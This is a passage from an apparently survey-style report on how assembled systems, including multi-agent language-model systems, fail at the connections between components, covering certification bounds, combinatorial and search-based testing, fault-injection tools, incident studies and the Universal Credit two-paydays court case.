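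Their own certificate assumes no model of how the components depend on one another. Four components have 16 possible patterns of success and failure on a case. The auditor runs the components on the same cases, counts how often each component, each pair and each group of three succeeds, and puts a margin of error around each rate. A program then searches every set of probabilities for the 16 patterns that fits those margins and finds the lowest probability that all four components succeed. If the margins contain the true rates, the true probabilities are among those searched, so the real system can't be less reliable than this lowest value. The method does assume that the test cases are independent draws from the work the system will do.

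The researchers applied this to 717 runs of four agents that all used Mistral Small. Using the rates for single agents and pairs, they could guarantee that all four succeed on at least 24.55 per cent of tasks. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this minimum to 41.16 per cent. All four actually succeeded on 53.3 per cent of the runs. Most of the remaining gap is an allowance for limited data, since the same rates without a margin of error would have placed the answer between 52.7 and 53.4 per cent.

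All four agents had worked on each of these tasks, so an auditor could have counted the runs in which all of them succeeded. An ordinary confidence limit on that count gives a floor of about 50 per cent, which is higher than the certificate's. Bhardwaj and colleagues provide for a direct count when the whole system has been run. The certificate is useful when the whole system has not been run, for example because four suppliers will test their products together only two or three at a time. The certificate becomes impractical for large systems because each extra component doubles the number of patterns, and fifty components have about 10^15.

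### Planning a joint test

To find out how often the agency's two reviewers miss the same wrong demand, an auditor needs to have both of them check the same set of demands that she knows are wrong. Testing each reviewer on a different set can't show the overlap, however large the sets are. If at least one reviewer catches each of 300 wrong demands, she can be 95 per cent confident that both miss less than about 1 per cent of such demands. To be equally confident that the rate is no higher than 0.25 per cent, the figure expected if the reviewers' errors were independent, she would need about 1,200 wrong demands with no joint miss.

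If there are more than two reviewers, she has to count the demands that all of them miss, because pairwise counts don't determine that number. The demands should resemble those the agency issues, since the overlap can differ greatly between kinds of cases. She also has to repeat the test when a supplier changes a model. If she uses a language model to decide which demands are wrong, its errors may coincide with the reviewers' errors.

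An auditor can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, both must be wrong about the false one. The agency could ask its reviewers, on separate occasions, whether a claimant was over the limit and whether the same claimant was within it. Counting these shared contradictions gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because two reviewers who consistently give the same wrong answer never contradict themselves.

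Auditors may also check the results after every case and stop as soon as they look good, which makes ordinary confidence limits unreliable. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a running score that starts at 1, rises with each success and falls with each failure. The auditor can stop and certify the system whenever the score reaches 20. If the system's chance of success on each new case never exceeds the rate she is testing against, she has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever certifying it.

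Joint testing becomes impossible when the permitted failure rate is extremely low. To show that two flight-control programs fail together less than once in a billion runs, engineers would need about three billion joint runs without a joint failure. In the NASA Langley Research Center paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low rates. A benefits agency can tolerate a much higher rate, and it can run a joint test with about a thousand wrong demands.

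## Experiments that search assembled systems for failures before release

A joint test of two reviewers measures an overlap that the auditor already suspects. To find failures that nobody suspects, testers have to run the whole system on many different cases. There are nearly always far more possible cases than they can run, so the failures they find depend largely on how they choose cases.

### Covering every pair of settings

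Suppose the agency's system has ten settings that are each on or off, such as whether it matches claims to tax records and whether it sends demands without review. These settings have 1,024 possible combinations. But if a failure depends on only two settings, a tester can find it much faster, because each test tries 45 pairs at once. Six tests are enough to cover all four on-off combinations of every pair.

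To build the six tests, she switches every setting off in one test. She then switches each setting on in exactly three of the other five, choosing a different group of three for each setting. There are ten ways to choose three tests from five, which is just enough for ten settings. Any two of these groups share at least one test, in which both settings are on. Because the groups differ, each setting is also on in at least one test where the other is off.

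The six tests can still miss a failure that needs three settings, because for 30 of the 120 possible trios, no test switches on all three. The demand for an unverified debt needed record matching, income estimates and demands without review, so a tester who assigned the settings at random would have a one in four chance of missing it. Twelve well-chosen tests cover every trio.

How many conditions a tester needs to combine depends on how many real failures require. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) counts them in 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system that stores and analyses scientific data, and compares the results with earlier counts for other software. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of conditions would have exposed 97 per cent of the flaws, and no flaw needed more than four.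 In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of failures, and none needed more than six. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, later studies of thousands of failure reports also found no failure that needed more than six.

These counts probably lean towards simple failures, because people are less likely to diagnose and report a failure that needs a rare combination. More than two thirds of the 342 medical recalls gave too little detail to be counted. Kuhn and colleagues also cite a test of planning software on a NASA spacecraft. Covering all pairs found over 80 per cent of some kinds of bug, but only about half of those in the program's engine and interfaces. An auditor would expect compositional failures to occur at interfaces.

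Nobody seems to have repeated the count for systems with learned components. A camera image can have a million pixels, and all of them can affect a detector's output, so it isn't clear what would count as one condition.

The number of tests grows quickly when inputs have more than two values. For 20 inputs with ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that covering every combination of four inputs may take 20,000 tests, although there are 10^20 combinations of all 20. Most real inputs have more than ten values, so testers sort the values into classes and assume that the system treats everything in a class alike. A bad choice of classes can hide a failure. The system wrongly refuses people on four-weekly pay only when three conditions hold: a four-weekly schedule, a wage between £600 and about £1,107, and a month with two paydays. A tester who covers every combination of three inputs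 will find this failure unless she uses £500 as her only example of a wage below the limit or doesn't think to vary the pay schedule.

Testers can also vary which programs they connect, as researchers did when they cross-tested the data-processing programs Spark and Hive. But testing combinations of inputs does not test the different orders in which events can occur. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences. The approval and cancellation that crossed in transit are an example of a failure caused by the order of events.

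### Searching for clashes between driving functions

A tester can use the result of each test to choose the next, rather than fixing all the tests beforehand. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) did this with two versions of a self-driving system from the company IEE. The system has four functions: keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, obeying traffic signs, braking for pedestrians, and braking for other obstacles.

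The functions can give opposite commands. If the car ahead speeds up to get through a changing traffic light, the distance function signals its own car to accelerate while the sign function signals it to brake. An integration component selects which command reaches the brakes, throttle and steering. There were two versions because IEE's engineers had written two sets of rules for resolving the clashes they knew about.

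Each test is a simulated drive. The search program sets the starting positions and speeds of the car, the car ahead and a pedestrian. It also sets the pedestrian's direction, the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of the fog. After the drive, the program gives it a score from 3 down to 0 for each pairing of a branch in the integration component's logic with a safety requirement, such as not hitting the pedestrian. A score above 2 means the drive never reached that branch. The score drops to 1 or below once the integration component has replaced the responsible function's command with a less safe one, such as weaker braking. From there, the score falls as the car gets closer to breaking the requirement, and it reaches 0 if the car breaks it. The program keeps the drives with the lowest scores, mixes and slightly alters their starting conditions, and runs the new drives.

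The researchers counted a failure only if the whole system broke a requirement that the responsible function met when running alone in the same conditions. This excludes faults inside a single function. They compared their full score with two simpler ones that earlier testers had used, running each search 20 times for 12 hours.

| What the score rewarded | Average failures found, version 1 | Average failures found, version 2 |
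|---|---|---|
| Reaching branches, unsafe replacement of commands, and broken requirements | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Reaching branches and broken requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Reaching branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

All of these searches, even those that found almost nothing, executed every branch of the integration component. So an auditor who knows that a supplier's tests covered 100 per cent of the code still knows little about whether they would have exposed a clash. The researchers showed IEE's engineers four randomly chosen failures. The engineers agreed that all four came from interactions between functions, said they had not known about them, and identified changes to the rules that would prevent them.

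Nobody knows how many failures the search missed. The number found levelled off after about ten hours, which could mean that few remained or that the search had stopped exploring new situations. Every drive had one pedestrian and one car ahead, so a failure that needs two pedestrians could not appear. The search tested models of the functions that engineers build before they write the final software. Failures are easier to fix at that stage, but the search could not find faults introduced later.

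The method needs a score that changes gradually as the system gets closer to failing. Distance from a pedestrian works well, but the approval or refusal of a benefits claim doesn't show how close the system came to failing. For the agency, a tester could take claimants whose average earnings are within the limit and score each by how close their total earnings for the month come to £1,200. If the search could vary the pay schedule, it would then move towards months with two paydays.

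### Joining separate tests into a loop

Some failures need more conditions than any existing test contains. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an outage at Amazon's cloud business in July 2024. During a routine upgrade, a bug in a program that manages servers caused it to move data from some of them to only a few others. Those servers then sent status reports so large that they arrived late. Because of the delay, the program classified the servers as unhealthy, removed them, and moved their data to more servers, which became overloaded in turn. The outage continued because removing servers kept making others look unhealthy.

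The paper's tool, also called CSnake, looks for such loops without having to trigger one. It uses fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault in a test run to see what else fails. CSnake first runs one of the system's existing tests normally, then repeats it with a single added fault, which may be an error raised by one line of code, a delay in a repeated operation, or a wrong result from a health check. It runs each version five times because timing varies between runs.

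CSnake injects a fault during a test. If another fault appears only when the first has been injected, CSnake records that the first causes the second. It also records an overload if an operation repeats significantly more often than before. When fault A causes fault B in one test and B causes C in another, CSnake joins the two links into a chain. If a chain returns to its starting fault, CSnake reports a possible loop.

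One of the loops was in HBase, a database that divides its tables into regions and assigns them to servers. CSnake assembled the loop from three tests.

| What the test was for | Fault that CSnake injected | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Creating and copying many tables | A delay in assigning regions | Assignment requests failed |
| Coping with server faults, using three servers | A failed assignment request | A check found too few servers to share the load |
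| The program that balances the load | A failed check | HBase kept repeating the assignments |

The repeated assignments add to the load, which delays assignments further and restarts the cycle. A single test would need many assignments, this specific balancing program, a small cluster and enough time to produce the whole loop, and none of HBase's more than 4,000 tests has all four.

Trying every fault in every test could take tens of millions of runs for one of these systems. CSnake therefore tries each fault in at most four tests on average. After trying each fault once, it groups faults with similar effects to avoid repeating nearly identical experiments. It then gives more runs to groups whose effects change from test to test, because loops often depend on links that appear only under certain conditions.

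Those conditions can also produce false chains. Suppose that a slow payments office makes the portal resend claims only when duplicate checking is on, and that resent claims slow the office only when it is off. Each link is real, but the loop they form can never happen. A complete check would work out whether all the conditions behind both links can hold together, which takes too much computing. CSnake checks only the code around the fault that the links share. It joins the links if the program took the same branches there in both tests and reached that code through the same two preceding calls.

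This could miss a conflict further away, such as a setting in another program. Qian and colleagues saw no contradictory chains among the loops that CSnake reported. Even so, a developer would have to reproduce a loop in one running system to confirm it.

After grouping near-duplicates, CSnake reported 121 possible loops in five widely used systems, two of which were versions of the same file-storage program. The researchers judged 17 to be real. Two of these appeared in both versions of the storage program, which leaves 15 distinct failures. Developers have confirmed five and fixed two, so the other ten rest on the researchers' judgement. Many of the false alarms were genuine chains that developers already knew about and accepted, such as heavy reading and writing slowing each other down. When the researchers allowed only one injected delay per loop, CSnake reported 54 possible loops, including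 16 of the 17 judged real.

CSnake found 11 of the 15 failures only by joining tests. Those 11 did not appear when the researchers injected a single fault and waited to see whether it led to the same fault again. Two established tools that disrupt a system from outside found none of the failures in the two systems where the researchers tried them. There is no estimate of how many loops CSnake missed, and it can't find a link that no existing test exercises.

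CSnake combines testing with computing in advance. It measures each link by running the system, then derives the loop from the links, much as the closure algorithm derives a forbidden demand from rules. Because the links come from test runs, nobody has to know them beforehand. But the tool needs the system's code and a large collection of tests. The researchers couldn't apply it to the Amazon outage because they had neither, and an outside auditor may often lack them too.

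### When a better component makes the system worse

Suppliers regularly replace components with more accurate ones. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that such a replacement can make the whole system worse, even after engineers retrain every model that uses the new component's output.

Improving one model can make the whole system worse if the new model discards information that another model needs. For example, a model might get better at telling cats from dogs by describing all dogs in nearly the same way. A second model that uses those descriptions to identify breeds then has less to work with, and retraining it can't restore the missing detail. Two models' errors can also offset each other, so correcting one makes the combined result worse. Or the new model may be better on average but worse on the cases the next component depends on most.

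The researchers found an example of the last problem in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. One model estimates how far each point shifts between the two images, and the system converts the shift into a distance. Nearby objects shift a lot and distant ones very little. An error of one pixel changes the distance by about 2 per cent when the true shift is 50 pixels, but by roughly 20 per cent when it is 5 pixels.

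The researchers replaced the original model, which had learned to minimise errors in distance, with one that had learned to minimise errors in the shift. The average error in the shift fell from 1.28 to 1.21. But when they retrained the detectors, one car detector fell from 39.9 to 38.8 on a standard accuracy score out of 100, and another lost almost a point. The new model was more accurate for nearby objects but less accurate for distant ones, and most of the cars were fairly far away.

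The car detectors lost little, but one pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.4 to 27.6. This was surprising, because the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new estimates were better. Wu and colleagues suspected that the detector had also learned from distant pedestrians, and that the noisier estimates for those had impaired it. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2. The drop therefore came from the interaction between the components.

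Some newer systems change themselves while in use. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of fake medical images that revises its own instructions in rounds. In one run, it accepted seven changes in a single round, each of which was safe on its own. Afterwards it recognised 94 per cent of real images but only 72 per cent of fakes, whereas before it had been better at recognising fakes. Ten more rounds did not undo the damage. This is one run of one system, but it fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that updates which pass separately can fail together.

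### What a clean test record proves

When none of these searches finds a failure, the auditor still can't say how rare failures are, because the testers chose cases likely to cause trouble. Estimating a failure rate requires cases that resemble the system's ordinary work.

Suppose she draws *n* such cases at random and sees no failures. If the system fails on each case with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher failure rate would make this result even less likely, so she can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no more than about 3/*n*.

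To show that a system fails less than once in a thousand cases, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in a million, the tester needs about three million. Developers of AI agents are already considering targets in this range. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a test of agents that configure computer networks, puts the acceptable chance of damaging an existing service at around one in 100,000. An agent would need about 300,000 runs without such damage to show that it meets this standard, however good its average score.

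Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by calculating how confident someone should be in a program if all they know is that it has run without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, that person should put the chance of another 1,000 such hours at 50%, and of another 9,000 at 10%. To reach 50% for a billion hours, they would have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

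Other evidence can strengthen the case, but usually not by much. If a supplier's last ten products all met their targets and nothing else is known, the same kind of reasoning gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. Fixing faults also brings diminishing gains, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

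Computers have since become much faster. If a trial takes a minute, one copy of a system needs nearly six years to run three million trials, but a thousand copies can finish in about two days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation has made long tests more feasible, but point out that the doubt is then about whether the test equipment is sound and the answers are judged correctly. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that others have attributed to them, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence.

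Running many trials doesn't help if they all miss the same failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that a long run of successes may mean that the program generating the test cases never produces the inputs that cause failure. If the agency tested its eligibility rule on a million claimants with monthly salaries without a failure, the formula would put the failure rate below three in a million. But with the mix of claimants assumed earlier, the true rate is one wrong refusal in 240 decisions. Trials can also be too similar to count separately. An auditor learns much less from a million decisions about the same hundred claimants than from a million decisions about different people.

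*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that certificates for AI agents based on test records hold only under assumptions that audits do not test, including that results carry over from the test to real use. An auditor who reports a limit of 3/*n* should therefore also report where the cases came from and how she decided that the answers were right.

The formula also requires the system to stay the same. When a supplier updates a component, the failure rate may change, and the count of clean trials has to start again from zero because the earlier trials were of a system that the agency no longer runs. Evidence that the new component is better doesn't solve this, since the model that estimated the shift between camera images more accurately made the car detectors worse. Littlewood and Strigini make the same argument about repairs. A repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on the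 harm it may do, and the only way they see to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without failure.

Starting from zero may even be too generous when the repair followed a failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes Littlewood and Wright's earlier result that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. Suppose the agency is aiming for one failure in a million trials and the system fails after 100,000. An auditor who ignores the past needs three million clean trials after the repair, while one who keeps the failure in the record needs about 4.6 million, which brings the total to 4.7 million.

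Evidence gathered before a change can keep some of its value if the change is small and engineers understand exactly how the changed component affects the rest of the system. Littlewood and Strigini recommend physical separation and simple connections between parts partly for this reason. Reusing older evidence is hard to justify for a language model that an outside company runs. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) counts the model's weights, instructions, document retrieval, filters and request routing as part of what a test assesses. The company may change any of these on its own, so the agency needs to know which version it tested and to be told about every change.

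Frequent updates can make a demanding target impossible to check. If five suppliers each update their component once a month, the system changes every six days on average. If each trial takes a minute, the agency would need to run about 350 copies of the system constantly to complete three million trials before the next update. For a target of one failure in a thousand, a single copy could finish the 3,000 trials in just over two days.

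## Studies of recorded failures in deployed systems

Some failures get past every test and appear only when the system is in use. Researchers have collected hundreds of them from incident reports and bug trackers. An auditor might hope to learn from these collections how common compositional failures are and whether they fall into a few kinds that she could put on a checklist.

### How often cloud systems fail between their parts

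Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, looked for compositional failures among whole cloud systems that are maintained separately. They read 55 public incident reports: 20 recent ones each from Google and Microsoft, and all 15 of Amazon's published summaries. Eleven (20 per cent) described such failures. In one, a monitor that was no longer registered reported that Google's user identification service was using no resources. The quota system treated the zero as the service's expected load and cut its quota, causing an outage that spread to YouTube and Gmail.

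The 20 per cent figure is rough. Cloud companies mostly publish their worst incidents, and the reports often gave so little detail that the researchers had to use their judgement. Even a random sample of 55 would be consistent with a true share from about 12 to 32 per cent.

The 20 per cent figure is also a share of incidents, not the chance that a connection will fail, because nobody counted the connections that worked. The share could be the same whether eleven failures occurred among a hundred connections or a million, although connecting systems would be far riskier in the first case.

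Tang and colleagues also searched the bug trackers of seven open-source data systems that companies often run together. They found 1,428 serious, resolved problems whose title or summary named at least two of the systems, and read a random 360. Of these, 120 (33 per cent) were interaction failures. In another 26, one system failed by itself and the other did not handle the failure. The paper's introduction gives 37 per cent for open-source systems, but that figure comes from 105 older reports. Interaction failures probably make up a much smaller share of all bugs, because most bug reports name only one system.

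*Who Watches the Watchers?*, by Gu, Tang and colleagues, presents a similar count for 412 failures of 13 operators, which are programs that upgrade, resize and repair other software. In 215 of the failures, the fault lay in how the operator dealt with something outside itself, and in 91 of those 215, that was the application it managed. The 91 are 22 per cent of all the failures studied. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 42 per cent, which is their share of the 215. Many of the 91 are hard to classify as compositional or not, because that depends on how much the operator's specification required.

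### What goes wrong at the connections

Of the 120 failures Tang and colleagues studied, 61 concerned the data that one system passed to another. For example, the storage system HDFS gave compressed files a size of −1, but the processing system Spark required every file size to be zero or more, so its jobs failed on those files. Another 39 failures concerned settings or monitoring. Often, one system had silently ignored or overwritten a setting meant for the other.

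The remaining 20 (17 per cent) concerned control, such as the allocation of computing resources. In one, a system called Flink requested resources and, every half-second, requested again any that had not arrived. When a large request took longer than that to fill, thousands of repeat requests piled up and overloaded the system that allocates resources.

The mix of causes changed over time. When the researchers applied the same criteria to bug reports from 2011 to 2014, control problems made up 69 per cent of the 39 interaction failures, compared with only a sixth of the later failures. The older reports cover a partly different set of systems, but an auditor who had based a checklist on them would have concentrated on control problems.

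An auditor may find it more useful to know where the failures occur. Developers usually keep the code that deals with another system in a separate module called a connector. Connectors made up less than 5 per cent of the code but received more than half of the fixes. The fixes were often narrow. For example, Spark's developers changed their check to accept −1, which did not help other programs that read compressed files from HDFS.

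Tang and colleagues then tested whether similar problems remained between Spark and Hive, a system that stores data in tables. They generated 422 valid and invalid values, wrote each through one interface, and read it back through the same interface or another. Valid data should come back unchanged, invalid data should cause an error or a warning, and all the interfaces should behave alike.

One study found 15 discrepancies. Developers acknowledged nine and confirmed two of those as bugs. Eight of the 15 go away if users change the default settings. In one case, a decimal number with too many digits causes an error in one interface but becomes an empty value in another. An agency that stored incomes through the second interface could lose one without warning.

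The testers didn't need a list of known failures, because any storage system should return data as it was written. But this check would not catch cases where people on four-weekly pay are wrongly refused, because the eligibility rule receives every payment exactly as the income feed sent it.

### Failures that nobody notices

Most of the 120 failures (74 per cent) involved a crash or something similar, but Tang and colleagues warn that people are more likely to notice and report crashes than silent errors. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) found a much larger share of silent failures in systems that combine language models with document search, tools and other software. Paul and Nandy sorted 150 incidents into 23 kinds. In 51 per cent of these incidents, the system kept passing its health checks while its output was wrong. People took 4.2 days on average to detect silent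 failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

In one incident, a scheduled job rebuilt a company's document index with a new model for converting text into numbers, but the search program still used the old model to convert questions. The search still returned documents, but they were irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. Nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later.

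Paul and Nandy also injected faults into a test system with six components, using one scenario for each of the 23 kinds of failure. They ran each scenario 100 times with and without each safeguard. Cutting off a component that kept failing reduced the average spread of a failure from 3.8 components to 0.4. Quality checks between components caught 73 per cent of silent failures. Paul and Nandy chose the safeguards for these kinds of failure and used only one test system, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds.

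The incident data also has weaknesses. Fifty-three of the incidents come from a few organisations that the paper does not name, so outsiders can't check them. One anecdote can't have happened as described. A threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 when passed between two programs, failed a test for exact equality, and caused the system to drop 23 per cent of its results. In standard double precision, numbers near 0.85 are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. These two decimals differ by only 10⁻¹⁷, so the computer would store them as the same number and the test would pass. This error doesn't discredit the other 149 incidents, but it suggests that nobody checked the accounts very carefully.

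The average for all silent failures is probably longer than 4.2 days. Paul and Nandy included an incident only if it had a documented cause and had either visibly affected users or set off an alert, which leaves out failures that went unnoticed or unexplained. The agency's wrong refusals could easily be among these, since a claimant who is refused one month and approved the next may not complain, and the records of both components would look normal.

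*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a single system, a personal assistant built on language models that Wu runs. The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but a person reading its output noticed about 70 per cent of the failures.

In the 13-hour case, the assistant saved some notes in HEARTBEAT.md, as it might in any other file, but the surrounding software reserved that file for a special purpose. When the file was not empty, the software instructed the model to answer with a fixed code if nothing needed attention, and another component removed that code from outgoing messages. As a result, none of the assistant's replies reached the user, although each component worked as intended.

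Wu reports that the failures that went unnoticed longest occurred where components met, such as between the declared configuration and what was actually running, and that no tests covered these points. The incidents come from one person's system, and no independent researcher classified them. The AI model Claude helped build the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper.

### Agents on benchmark tasks

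Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* The runs were attempts at benchmark tasks, such as programming and maths problems, so they are not a record of failures in deployed systems. Most used models from 2024 or early 2025. Six experts examined about 150 runs and identified 14 kinds of failure, and a language model then labelled all the runs. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

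The most common failures were repeating steps already taken (15.7 per cent), acting against the agent's stated reasoning (13.2 per cent), and not recognising that the task was complete (12.4 per cent). Some failures clearly involved an interaction between agents. In one run, an agent did not tell another what format a username needed, the other did not ask, and the logins kept failing. But an agent can repeat a step without the others having caused it, so the percentages don't show how many failures were compositional.

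Cemri and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete, and later work has found gaps. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026) describes a detector for clashes between agents that change shared data. The detector found none in 600 of Cemri and colleagues' runs, because most of the systems they sampled exchange messages and share little data. An auditor who used the 14 kinds of failure as a full checklist would therefore not look for such clashes, even in a system where agents constantly update the same records.

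A list of problems drawn from failed runs can include some that are just as common in successful ones. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) compared failed runs with successful ones, which most failure studies do not do. They took 1,048 of Cemri and colleagues' runs, added 780 new ones, and had a language model look for smaller errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves, such as a failed tool call or an invented fact. These errors appeared in 75.2 per cent of failed runs and 54.3 per cent of successful ones. By their counts, 89 per cent of the runs with such an error failed, as did 77 per cent of the runs without one. Finding such an error in a failed run is therefore weak evidence that it caused the failure.

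To test for causes directly, the researchers went back to the point of an error, corrected it, and let the system continue. They compared this with continuing from the same point without a correction. In four of seven set-ups, correcting the error raised the share of failed runs that then succeeded by 23 to 46 percentage points. In the other three, it made no clear difference. In one of those three, 42 per cent of the failed runs succeeded when the researchers reran them from that point without a correction, so the original failures may have been partly due to chance.

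How researchers label failures can also determine which kind looks most common. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) found that the reasoning failures of twelve language models often fitted more than one category. The labelling program tried the categories in a fixed order and kept one label per failure. Swapping two of its tests changed the leading category for eleven of the twelve models. Paul and Nandy also put each incident under one heading, so an auditor should not rely much on their finding that retrieval failures (25 per cent) outnumber generation failures (21 per cent), especially as retrieval failures often lead to generation failures.

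### Whether past failures help to find new ones

A category that fits a failure afterwards may not have helped anyone find it beforehand. Gu and colleagues describe an operator that switches a PostgreSQL database to a standby copy when the main one fails. The operator first chose a copy that was still starting up, which caused an outage. It later chose one that had fallen behind, which lost data, and then one that lacked the role it needed to take over. All three failures fit the heading "violated precondition", but the developers learned of each precondition only from the failure.

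The researchers also tested how well their catalogue applied to new failures. They built a tool that gives operators commands, causes faults such as crashes and network delays, and monitors the effect on the application. It found 86 new bugs in six operators, and developers have confirmed 53 of them. Only 32 of the 86 (37 per cent) matched the specific code patterns that the researchers had catalogued from past failures.

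The catalogue's four broad headings did better, covering 59 of the 86, partly because the researchers had designed the tests around them. The other 27 were internal faults that the interactions had triggered. Broad headings can still help in choosing what to try, such as delaying one command until after the next. The tool then has to run the system to find out which commands must not be swapped.

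Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, had more success with a list of known kinds of failure. They studied AI agents that operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing. In one failure, an agent tried to click a "send" button, but its own transparent status window covered the button and received the click, so the message was never sent. They derived 11 patterns from 335 failures in 40 applications and wrote a program that searches code for missing safeguards without running it.

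On 20 new applications, the program found 86 of 112 known defects (77 per cent) and raised 64 false alarms, so 57 per cent of its reports were correct. These results are good evidence that some kinds of failure recur across products. But the researchers sorted the 112 defects into the same 11 patterns, so the test doesn't measure how well the program would find new kinds of failure. The program found every defect in four of the patterns, where the missing safeguard belonged next to the code that needed it. It did worse when the safeguard depended on several components, which is where compositional failures are most likely.

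Wu's records suggest that lists of checks work best against failures that have already happened. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the audit checks in place beforehand would have caught none of them, though they might have given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the checks did not cover that type of problem. Checks that Wu added afterwards would stop 13 of the 15 from happening again. These results don't show how many failures the earlier checks prevented, because a problem caught in time would never have become an incident.

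An auditor can also start from what the components require instead of from past failures. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) does this for AI agents on hosting platforms, deriving requirements from the documentation of both the agent software and the platform, then examining whether ordinary events such as a restart violate them. This could reveal a failure that has never happened, but only if someone has written the requirement down. Of the 86 bugs that Gu and colleagues found, 46 broke a rule about how to manage the application, and for 13 of those the researchers could find no document describing the rule.

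## Four accidents re-examined: could they have been computed?

Catalogues of past failures have helped researchers find some new ones, but they miss many others. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to expect this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems will have accidents that nobody can foresee, however carefully people design and run them. This section tests his idea on four recent, well-documented failures by asking what an auditor would have needed to know to predict each one.

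### Perrow's thesis and Leveson's reply

Perrow classified systems by two features. In a complex system, components affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, which leaves little time to step in. Perrow considered a dam tightly coupled but simple. He considered a university complex but loosely coupled, so people there can usually notice a problem and improvise. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine in ways nobody has imagined and spread before the operators understand them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. He also thought extra safety devices could cause accidents, because each one adds new interactions.

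Leveson agrees that interactions cause many accidents, but she and three colleagues argued in 2009 that Perrow was too pessimistic, because engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled to make a system. Perrow mainly considered one remedy, redundancy, and he was right that adding spare components makes a system more complex. But engineers can also remove a hazard or enforce a limit, and a limit can work even if nobody predicted the events that would otherwise break it. For example, a switch that turns off a microwave oven when its door opens protects people no matter why the door opened.

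### Two salaries in one month

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes. Employers report each wage payment to the tax authority, which passes the report to the Department for Work and Pensions. The department's software adds up the wages received in each "assessment period", a month counted from the date of the person's claim, and uses the total to reduce the benefit. In 2018, a working parent who also got help with housing costs could earn £192 in each period without losing any benefit, and lost 63p for every pound above that.

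Danielle Johnson earned £472 a month serving school dinners. Because she had claimed on 31 August 2017, her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. Her employer paid her on the last day of the month, or earlier if the banks were closed that day. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) sets out the calendar for 2018. Part of it appears here, with the reduction for someone on her wage.

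| Assessment period | Paydays in the period | Reduction in benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February to 30 March | 28 February and 29 March | £474 |
| 31 March to 29 April | none | £0 |
| 30 April to 30 May | 30 April | £176 |
| 31 May to 29 June | 31 May and 29 June | £474 |
| 30 June to 30 July | none | £0 |

The March salary arrived on the 29th because the 30th was Good Friday and the 31st was a Saturday. Receiving two salaries in one monthly period and none in the next reduced the benefit by £474 in total, compared with £353 for one salary in each, because the claimant could use the £192 allowance only once. Each period without a salary therefore cost the claimant £121. The four such periods in 2018 cost £484, close to the £500 a year that Johnson told the court she was losing.

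The swings from month to month did further damage. Claire Woods, another of the four mothers who brought the case, received £64 in one month and well over £1,000 in others. She used food banks, and she turned down a promotion because of its effect on her benefit. Erin Barrett fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and twice attempted suicide. The court thought the problem might affect 85,000 claimants.

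Two courts disagreed about whether every component had worked correctly. The High Court held that the department had misread its own regulations, which would make the calculation a component fault. On the Court of Appeal's view, the failure was compositional. The court held that the department had read the regulations correctly and that the employers' reports were accurate and on time, but it still found the result unlawful because no reasonable minister would have refused to make an exception for these claimants.

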